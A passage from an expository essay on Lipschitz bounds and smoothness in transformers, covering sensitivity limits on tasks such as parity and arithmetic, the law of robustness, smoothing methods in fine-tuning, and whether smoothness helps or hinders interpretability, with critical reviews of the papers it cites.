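| 1 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 1 and −1 | 0.731 |
| 20 | 5 and −5 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 10 and −10 | 0.99995 |

Even with a bound of 1, the right answer has the higher score for both prompts. The model just can't be confident about it.

### Dividing the scores keeps every top choice

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz bound of 1 does not make networks too rigid. If a classifier's scores have a Lipschitz constant L, dividing them all by L gives a classifier with constant 1. The division doesn't change which score is highest, so the new classifier makes the same choices. It is no more robust, because the highest score's lead over the next shrinks by the same factor as the constant.

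A model with a Lipschitz bound can also separate two classes with a boundary as intricate as we like. Its output can be the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by one unit changes this distance by at most one unit, whatever the boundary's shape. Béthune and colleagues trained a network with a bound of 1 to fit this function for a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve. They trained another on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the labels assigned at random, and it reproduced 99.96% of those labels.

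They concede that a bound of 1 limits a model on tasks where the output's size matters, such as predicting next-token probabilities. If the correct token leads its only rival by 10, softmax gives it a probability of 0.99995. Dividing both scores by 100 reduces the lead to 0.1 and the probability to 0.525. The drop is larger with a realistic vocabulary. A token that leads each of 49,999 others by 20 has a probability of 0.9999, but after the same division its probability is about 1 in 41,000. A program that always picks the highest-scoring token would still write the same text, but one that samples from the probabilities would choose tokens almost uniformly at random.

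Multiplying the scores by 100 just before softmax restores the original probabilities, but also the original sensitivity. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature, although in language models the temperature usually divides the scores. They show that raising the multiplier has the same effect on training as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant.

The multiplier matters because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. An unconstrained network's loss can approach zero as its scores grow, but in the first row of the table above, the average loss can't fall below 0.576. Béthune and colleagues argue that the default multiplier of 1 partly caused the poor accuracy of Lipschitz-constrained networks in earlier work. With a well-chosen loss setting, a small network with a bound of 1 correctly classified 88.2% of held-out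 images on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes.

A small multiplier reduces accuracy on rare cases first. In a toy example, each of two classes had one cluster with 90% of its points and another with 10%. The trained network treated the small clusters as noise when the multiplier was small, and fitted them when it was large. As the multiplier approaches zero, training maximizes the average distance by which inputs are inside their class. Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier trained this way can be wrong almost half the time, even on two classes that don't overlap.

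Small transformers lost accuracy under an enforced bound, but the bound alone doesn't explain the drop if the unconstrained baseline has a finite Lipschitz constant. Dividing the baseline's scores by a large enough number would then give a model with a bound of 10 and the baseline's full accuracy. The drop must therefore come from how the researchers enforced the bound, layer by layer, and from a training loss that penalizes flat probabilities. Division doesn't work for a mixture-of-experts model whose output jumps, because it shrinks the jump without removing it.

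### Why one token matters less in a longer text

Attention also limits a transformer's sensitivity to single tokens in long texts. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that changing one token in a text of n tokens changes the transformer's output by at most C/n, where C depends on the model but not on the text. The bound doesn't apply to the token at which the model produces its output. The limit comes from averaging, as in the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues. Hahn's proof assumes bounded attention scores and Lipschitz functions between the attention layers.

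Hahn applied this to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Flipping any digit reverses the correct answer, so the model's output has to change a lot in response to a one-digit edit. With C = 100 and a string of 10,000 digits, flipping the first digit can change the lead of "odd" over "even" by at most 0.01. At best, the model favors the correct answer by 0.005 on both the original and the flipped string, which gives that answer a probability of 0.50125. Every string has a partner that differs only in the first digit, so as strings get longer, the average loss over all strings approaches log 2 (about 0.693), the loss from guessing.

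As with dividing the scores, low confidence doesn't rule out correct answers. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that solves parity for strings of every length. In outline, it works as follows:

1. An attention layer averages the digits, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones.
2. Each position i compares i/n with k/n, and only position k marks itself.
3. A second attention layer compares the odd positions with the even ones to find out which group contains the mark.

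The correct answer always has the higher score, but its lead shrinks as the string grows. Chiang and Cholak then added layer normalization, which magnifies small differences, and brought the loss as close to zero as they wanted. This doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem, because layer normalization with ε = 0 isn't Lipschitz. With ε above 0, the theorem's limit applies again for long enough strings.

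They also proposed multiplying attention scores by log n, which helps with tasks that depend on one particular token. Suppose that token's score is 1 higher than all the others. In a text of 10,000 tokens, ordinary attention gives it about 0.03% of the weight. If we multiply the scores by log n, its weight before normalization is n times that of any other token, so it gets about half the total at any length. The scores are then no longer bounded, so the 1/n limit doesn't apply.

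### Sensitivity bounds for masked transformers

Masked attention weakens this limit, because early positions average over only a few tokens and can react strongly to a change. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that changing one token other than the last moves the output of an L-layer masked transformer by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n.

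Changing the first token shows where the logarithms come from. After one layer, the vector at position j has changed by at most a multiple of 1/j. In the second layer, the last position averages these changes, which gives at most a multiple of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n, or about (ln n)/n. Each further layer adds another factor of ln n. For every depth, Qiao and colleagues construct a transformer with uniform attention that reaches this rate, so no general bound can shrink faster.

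The bound eventually goes to zero as the text gets longer, but for deep models this takes far too many tokens to matter in practice. At a million tokens, the factor multiplying C is about 0.000014 with two layers and about 10²⁹ with 32 layers. With 32 layers, the factor keeps growing until the text has about 3 × 10¹³ tokens, and it drops below 1 only after about 10⁶⁸ tokens.

Qiao and colleagues use the bound to prove that no fixed transformer can do arithmetic on problems of every length while always preferring the right next token by a fixed margin. This holds even if the model writes out intermediate steps, a case that Pasten and colleagues' continuity theorem left open. Two very long problems can differ in one digit and have different answers. As long as the model writes the same steps for both, the two texts still differ in only one token. At the first step where the texts must diverge,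 the model's scores for the two problems are almost equal, so it can't prefer a different token for each by the required margin.

Without the margin, the result is weaker. Two such problems still confine the difference between two of the model's fixed output offsets to a narrow interval, whose width shrinks to zero as the problems get longer. If the steps can be written in only one permitted way and the trained weights follow a continuous probability distribution, the chance of meeting all these conditions is zero.

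Their layer formula leaves out normalization. The argument should still hold for normalization with ε above 0, which is Lipschitz, but Chiang and Cholak's construction shows how it can fail when ε = 0. The sensitivity bound also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, two scores either tie or differ by at least a fixed minimum, which later layers can amplify. Qiao and colleagues prove separately that a transformer that rounds its calculations can't solve arithmetic problems of every length either, because it eventually gives the same output for different numbers of repetitions of the same pattern.

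The researchers also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Each model answered in a single response and also worked as an agent, choosing one operation at a time and storing each result outside the model. At 30 operations, accuracy was higher with the agent by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. This supports breaking long calculations into steps, but it doesn't test the sensitivity bound, because the bound allows large changes at such short lengths.

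### Smooth memorization needs more parameters

The limits so far apply to a model of any size. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that depends on the number of parameters. They call it the law of robustness. If a model with p parameters fits N noisy training examples with d-dimensional inputs, then, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors,

K ≥ √(Nd/p).

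A model needs roughly N parameters to fit N examples in d dimensions, but about N × d to fit them with a Lipschitz constant near 1. If a model with a million parameters fits a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least about 32. Lowering this limit to about 1 takes a billion parameters.

The law assumes that the labels contain some randomness that the inputs don't explain, and that the model fits the training labels more closely than the true pattern alone would allow, which requires memorizing part of the noise. The weights can't be extremely large, and a small change in them must change the function only a little. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any Lipschitz function is close to its average at nearly all inputs, as it is for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The formula assumes that inputs have length about 1.

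The proof counts functions:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant K. By isoperimetry, its value at a random input is rarely much further than K/√d from its average.
2. To fit the noise, it has to deviate in the right direction at many of the N inputs at once. The probability of this is at most about exp(−Nd/K²).
3. Apart from tiny differences, a model with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) functions.
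4. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about Nd/K², which rearranges to the law.

A language model's size and training data shouldn't be put into this formula. Kimi K2, for example, trained on about 15 times as many tokens as it has parameters, far too many for it to memorize all the unpredictable ones. Texts are also isolated points in embedding space, and it isn't clear that they satisfy isoperimetry. The law does suggest that smoothness would most limit a model's ability to memorize arbitrary details. Learning a general pattern that is itself smooth doesn't require a larger Lipschitz constant.

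### A transformer that can approximate any function within the bound

An architecture built to satisfy a Lipschitz bound may be unable to express some functions that also satisfy it, so the model might lose more flexibility than the bound requires. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove that one modified transformer avoids this problem, at least when its output is a single number.

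A layer can be designed to take a step downhill on a convex function g, which is one that never curves downward. In one dimension, the step replaces x with x − ηg′(x), where η is the step size. The slope of this map is 1 − ηg″(x). Because g is convex, g″ is never negative, so if ηg″ is at most 2, the slope lies between −1 and 1 and the layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Furuya and colleagues make attention fit this pattern by using one matrix A to compute both the scores and the values, and by subtracting the result instead of adding it. The second derivative of g is then the variance of the value vectors under the attention weights, the same quantity that makes ordinary attention steep. In their layer, this variance causes contraction as long as the step is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of any value vector.

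The theorem treats the token being processed (the query) separately from the rest of the text (the context). It covers any function on a bounded region that has a Lipschitz bound of 1 in the query and C in the context. For any error ε above zero, some transformer of this type satisfies the same bounds and stays within ε of the function everywhere on that region. The proof, which resembles the cone construction above, shows that the architecture can match any two permitted values at two inputs and can represent the maximum or minimum of two such networks. Combining enough of these maxima and minima approximates the whole function.

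The limit on parity still applies under the theorem, because it follows from the theorem's definition of distance. Furuya and colleagues measure the distance between two contexts by how far their tokens have to move on average to turn one context into the other. Moving one of n tokens by a distance r counts as a distance of r/n between contexts, so the output of a function with bound C can change by at most Cr/n. For the output to change by 1 when one of 10,000 tokens moves by one unit, C must be at least 10,000.

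The theorem is also hard to apply to language models in practice. A language model outputs a vector of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and Furuya and colleagues expect vector outputs to need a different proof because vectors have no natural maximum. The theorem gives no limit on the size of the network. The first and last matrices also have no norm limits, so the design doesn't guarantee the bound on the whole network. Each layer's permitted step depends on the region its inputs can occupy, which is hard to estimate.

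### Penalizing sensitivity during fine-tuning

Experiments suggest that some smoothing helps language models handle new inputs. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2025) fine-tuned OPT models and Llama 2 on GLUE, a set of English classification tasks such as judging sentiment. Their method, JacHess, penalizes large Jacobians and Hessians of the model's intermediate layers with respect to the token embeddings. A Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of one output, so the penalty discourages both steep slopes and slopes that change quickly.

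Computing these matrices in full would take too long. JacHess instead draws a random vector v from a standard normal distribution and uses backpropagation to compute vᵀJ. The average squared length of vᵀJ equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in J, so averaging over a few random vectors estimates that sum. For the Hessians, it also samples only some of each layer's outputs. The penalty needs no labels, so Jukić and Šnajder could alternate between training on labelled examples and smoothing the model on unlabelled text.

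Smoothing raised average GLUE scores by 2 to 4.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The models also did better on text from other domains, and smoothing on separate unlabelled text helped more than smoothing on the training examples alone. Calibration improved too: the models' predicted probabilities were closer to how often they were right. Some of that improvement might come from less extreme output scores, which can fix overconfidence without making the model better at telling inputs apart.

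JacHess sets no Lipschitz bound. It lowers sensitivity at the texts used in training, but the sum of squares it penalizes covers all directions, so that sum can fall a lot while sensitivity in the steepest direction stays the same. If a Jacobian has one singular value of 3 and a hundred of 1, the square root of the sum of their squares is 10.4. Halving the hundred small values reduces it to 5.8, but the local Lipschitz constant is still 3. The results also come from GLUE, where the model chooses from a few labels, so they don't show how the penalty would affect next-token prediction.

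### An optimizer tested on impossible languages

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a smoothness-inspired method on next-token prediction. They trained models on "impossible languages", versions of English altered in ways not found in any human language. Some shuffle or reverse the words in each sentence, and others move a verb's singular or plural marker several places to the right.

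The Lipschitz-Optimizer starts with an ordinary AdamW update. It then penalizes large weights, applies a hard cap to the singular values, and pulls the weights towards their starting values, with a learned limit on how far they can move. The table compares perplexities with and without this optimizer.

| Altered English | Ordinary optimizer | Lipschitz-Optimizer | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
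| Fixed shuffle | 7.37 | 6.97 | 5.4% |
| Random shuffle | 9.38 | 9.02 | 3.8% |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 5.47 | 5.11 | 6.6% |
| Whole sentence reversed | 5.07 | 4.81 | 5.1% |
| Marker four tokens late | 5.35 | 5.02 | 6.2% |
| Marker four words late | 6.11 | 5.73 | 6.2% |

Jia and colleagues describe the improvement as 3% to 5%, slightly less than these numbers imply. They also report that their optimizer got as far in 200 steps as the ordinary one did in 500. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama 3.2 3B reaches a perplexity of 6.01 on the fixed shuffle with the ordinary optimizer, which is better than either result in the table. If the comparison used the same model, as its loss curves did, its runs were probably shorter. That would make it better evidence of faster learning than of a better final model.

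They propose that a smaller Lipschitz constant makes the model less sensitive to disrupted word order, so it can rely more on meaning, but they don't test this. They measured neither Lipschitz constants nor spectral norms, and they didn't remove the parts of the optimizer one at a time to see which helped. Keeping the weights near their pretrained values could by itself improve fine-tuning on a small dataset.

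They also didn't run the new optimizer on the unaltered English controls, so we can't tell whether it helps impossible languages in particular. Perplexity fell even for the random shuffle, which has no rule to learn, and this suggests that the optimizer improves training in general. Without the English runs, the claim that the optimizer makes reversed and marker-shifted languages easier than English rests on a comparison that is unfair to English. The claim also holds for only two of the four.

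The theory behind the explanation also has problems. Jia and colleagues treat an altered sentence as natural English plus a disturbance and argue that a good model's output should barely change. But reversing a sentence changes which token comes next, so a model that has learned the reversed language must give a very different output. They also argue that residual connections can't raise the whole model's Lipschitz constant above the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. But a residual block x + φ(x) with φ(x) = x doubles every distance, although its only matrix has spectral norm 1.

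## Does smoothness make a model harder to understand?

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a model hard to understand. There is nevertheless an argument that smoothness makes a model both flexible and opaque:

1. A smooth map places related inputs close together.
2. The model can therefore generalize by degrees, treating a new input much like its neighbours.
3. A continuum has no built-in boundaries between concepts.
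4. So the property that makes the model flexible also makes it opaque.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it.

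### Testing the premises

Smoothness ensures that related inputs have nearby representations only if the inputs are already close in the input norm. Prompts with the same meaning can be far apart in that norm, and then training has to bring their representations together.

Smooth generalization works when the right answer also changes gradually, as it does when "cold" becomes "chilly", but not when a single word reverses the answer.

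A function on a continuous space can create boundaries that the space itself doesn't have. For example, picking the highest-scoring token divides the final activations into regions, however small the model's Lipschitz constant is. Activation plateaus may also mark concept boundaries inside the network. A Lipschitz bound only limits how steeply the output can change at a boundary.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a model is hard to understand because its concepts lack sharp boundaries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and found that the activations for different temperatures lay along a line. Moving an activation along this line smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot". There is no exact point on the line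 where cold ends, but an activation's position still predicts the model's answer. Recording that position as a single number preserves information that would be lost by sorting the activations into "cold" and "hot".

### Other sources of opacity

A huge lookup table is neither smooth nor easy to understand. If a table has a million random entries, we can't use one entry to predict the next, and no full description of the table is much shorter than the table itself.

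Smoothness makes a function easier to describe, but even a smooth function can be impractical to describe in high dimensions. Suppose a function takes one number between 0 and 1 and outputs one number. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, five evenly spaced measurements are enough to predict every output to within 0.1. If the constant is 100, we need 500. If the function with constant 1 instead takes ten such numbers, and we measure distance by the largest change in any of them, the same method needs 5¹⁰ measurements, almost ten million. With 4,096 numbers, it needs about 10²⁸⁶³.

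Depth can add complexity that the Lipschitz constant doesn't measure. A network that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half 20 times has about a million straight pieces, each with a slope of about plus or minus a million. Dividing the output by 2²⁰ lowers the constant to 1. But if the model answers "yes" whenever the output is above the middle of its range, the answer still flips about a million times.

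Concepts also share parts of the network. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and single attention heads respond to several kinds of features, so splitting a network into neurons and heads doesn't separate its functions. The Lipschitz constant doesn't determine whether this happens. Suppose each coordinate of the residual stream stood for one concept. We could rotate the stream, undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, and rotate each layer's output to match. The model's answers and its Lipschitz constants would stay the same, but each coordinate would now mix many concepts.

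Some models are hard to understand because they use unfamiliar methods. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to use a Fourier transform to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. Researchers recognized the method only afterwards.

### How far a local explanation holds

Smoothness may instead make a model easier to understand, because it keeps explanations valid when the input changes slightly. A common kind of explanation is a linear one, which predicts that a step v changes the output by J(x)v, as in "raising this feature by one unit raises the score for 'yes' by two".

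If the map has Lipschitz bound L, a step of length r changes the output by at most Lr. The linear explanation also predicts a change of at most Lr, so its error is at most 2Lr, and the worst case is when the two changes point in opposite directions. This is a poor guarantee, because predicting no change has an error of at most Lr. The function |x| shows that the 2Lr bound can't be lowered in general. Just to the right of the corner at x = 0, the linear explanation predicts that the output will keep falling as x moves left, but the output rises once x passes the corner.

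A better guarantee requires the Jacobian to change slowly. If the Jacobian itself has Lipschitz constant M in the region, then adding up the errors along the step gives

‖f(x + v) − f(x) − J(x)v‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ M · tr · r dt = Mr²/2.

The table compares the guarantees for L = 1 and M = 4.

| Distance r | Predicting no change | Linear explanation, using L | Linear explanation, using M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
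| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

A small L doesn't imply a small M. The function 0.01 sin 100t has L = 1 but M = 100. Its slope is 1 at t = 0 and about −1 at t = 0.031, so an explanation that is correct at the first point has the wrong sign at the second. In a ReLU network the Jacobian usually jumps at the corners, so no finite M exists. A transformer with differentiable parts has a finite M on bounded inputs, but a layer-by-layer bound on M would be very loose, because the chain rule for second derivatives multiplies together the first-derivative bounds of many layers.

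For text, the nearest alternative word may also be too far away for the gradient to predict the model's answer there. If two embeddings are 0.5 apart and M = 100, the error bound is 12.5, which is useless for most purposes. This seems to be a problem in practice, because Marro and colleagues found that most of the change in a language model's answer happens in a short part of the line between two embeddings. The gradient at one word can therefore predict the answer at the other badly. The same applies to activations on a plateau, where a gradient near zero correctly predicts that small moves have little effect but doesn't show which larger moves would change the output.

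### Gradients of 1-Lipschitz image classifiers

Older work on images provides some evidence that networks with a Lipschitz bound have more useful gradients. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's score, using the gradient of the score with respect to the image. These maps are often noisy in ordinary classifiers.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained classifiers with a Lipschitz bound of 1, using a loss based on optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They prove that if two classes are far enough apart, the ideal network f for this loss has a simple property. For almost every image x, the point

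x − f(x) · ∇f(x)

lies on the boundary between the classes, and no boundary point is closer to x. The gradient therefore gives the direction of the smallest change that would alter the decision, and |f(x)| gives its size.

The table shows the fidelity and stability of the saliency maps. Fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to a set of pixels and the drop in the score when noise replaces those pixels. Stability is the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images. The paper reports 1 minus this correlation, so its values are converted here.

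| Images | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Stability, 1-Lipschitz | Stability, ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Faces with or without a moustache (CelebA) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The maps also matched the regions that people consider important more closely than maps from more than 100 other networks did. The constrained classifier was less accurate on ImageNet, at 67% compared with 75%, though doubling its parameters raised its accuracy to 70%. Training took three to six times as long.

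The bound of 1 can't explain these improvements by itself. Dividing an ordinary classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant would give it the same bound without changing the ranking of the pixels or the correlations in the table. The improvements must come from how the researchers built and trained the networks. The loss, the weight matrices and the activation function all differed from those of the ordinary classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

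The guarantee of Mr²/2 doesn't explain the results either, because the activation function sorts pairs of numbers, which creates corners where the Jacobian can jump. Even the constrained networks had fairly unstable maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.49. Serrurier and colleagues note that an earlier study by Fel and colleagues, using its own measures, also found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks.

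### Sparse autoencoders and curved shapes

Much work on understanding language models looks for concepts in their activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

z = ReLU(xW), and x ≈ zD.

Each row of D is one feature, and z holds the features' weights. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few features. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, D might contain 32,768 features, of which about 64 are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

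This method suits concepts that are separate directions. If a concept forms a curve instead, such as the loop of weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the features can represent it:

- **Compact capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active all along the curve, and their weights act as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own short stretch, such as a single day.
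- **Dilution:** many overlapping features share the curve, and no small group is enough to reconstruct it.

They prove that an idealized encoder achieves compact capture if the list contains the right directions, the features are close enough to perpendicular, and the reconstruction is accurate. Their definition allows at most k features to capture a shape that spans k dimensions. But the weights of a real sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so two features reach only the wedge between them. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three features, although it spans only two dimensions.

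To test real activations, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They measured how well the best few features could reconstruct curves for quantities such as temperature, age, colour and year. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the curves span, which indicates dilution. On the year curve, some features were active once every ten years and tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a temperature example in which one feature, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve, and another, about extreme heat, is active at the other.

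Dilution gives some support to the argument that continuous concepts make a model opaque. A line of temperatures has no natural dividing points, and individual features matched poorly between autoencoders. But when the researchers compared the autoencoders only on activations from a single curve, their features represented the curve in very similar ways. The curve is therefore more stable across autoencoders than the individual features are, and much of the difficulty comes from describing it one direction at a time.

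Grouping the features can partly recover the curves. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by fitting an Ising model, from physics, to data on which features are active together. The model separates direct links between two features from the effects of how often each is active and of indirect links through other features. Strong links can be negative as well as positive, because two features that cover different parts of a curve are rarely active together. The groups included temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty about scientific measurements.

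The evidence for this grouping method is still limited. Its comparison with four other measures of similarity used only nine features, three from each of three known curves. Statistics on which features are active together worked about as well as the Ising model, while comparing the features' directions failed. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. They also say the word "manifold" is partly a hope, since it is not yet known whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

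Another approach is to change the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new design and proves that its best possible solution recovers certain kinds of data in which each point lies on one of several manifolds. Language model activations may not fit this description, since the activation for "It's hot on Wednesday" could combine a position on the temperature curve with one on the weekday loop.

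### A theorem about finitely many meanings

In *How to Tame Your LLM*, Wyss (2025) claims that a language model's continuous states reduce to a finite set of meanings. If this were true, smooth dynamics would make language models easier to understand.

The argument uses a transfer operator, which takes any quantity that depends on the model's current state and gives its expected value after one more token. Some patterns, called eigenfunctions, keep their shape at each step and are multiplied by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. After ten steps, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 has shrunk to 35% of its size, and one with eigenvalue 0.1 to a ten-billionth. If only a few eigenvalues are large, only a few patterns matter after many steps. Wyss divides the states into "basins" according to which of these patterns is largest in absolute value, and treats each basin as a meaning.

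The theorem assumes that the states stay in a bounded region and that each step is differentiable with a bounded Jacobian, and therefore Lipschitz. It also assumes that the process has a stable long-run distribution and that the transfer operator is compact, so its eigenvalues shrink towards zero. The proof of collapse further assumes that the eigenvalues drop sharply after the first few. A Lipschitz bound does not imply compactness or the sharp drop, which together produce the finite number of patterns.

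Compactness fails in the case the main proof covers, where the current state completely determines the next. For example, rotating a circle by a fixed angle moves a pattern around without shrinking it, so infinitely many patterns persist. The same happens in any such system unless its long-run distribution is confined to finitely many states. Wyss suggests averaging over a limited number of steps, but averaging has no effect if the map leaves every state unchanged.

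Wyss also argues that choosing tokens at random makes the operator compact, because the next state then has a continuous probability density. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are at most 50,000 possible next states from any given state, and a distribution over finitely many points has no continuous density.

Even when the operator is compact and its eigenvalues drop sharply, the basins need not correspond to meanings. Suppose a point moves around a circle by a random angle at each step, with a standard deviation of 100°. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.22, 0.22, 0.0023 and so on, with a sharp drop after the third. The three leading patterns are a constant, cos θ and sin θ. If we scale them to the same average size, Wyss's rule divides the circle into four quarters and assigns opposite quarters to the same basin. But the circle is uniform, so the positions of these boundaries depend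 only on where we start measuring θ, and any starting point gives equally valid patterns.

The paper's experiment doesn't test the assumptions on a model that generates text. Wyss used a separate encoder to turn short sentences from six domains, such as mathematics and narrative, into vectors, then built an operator from the distances between the vectors. This measures how the sentences cluster, but not how a language model moves from one state to the next. The eigenvalues dropped after the third, although Wyss announces six dominant dimensions in the introduction. When Wyss resampled the data, the basins agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.504, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A very small decision tree reproduced about 90% of the basin labels, which shows that the basins have simple boundaries, but not that they correspond to meanings.
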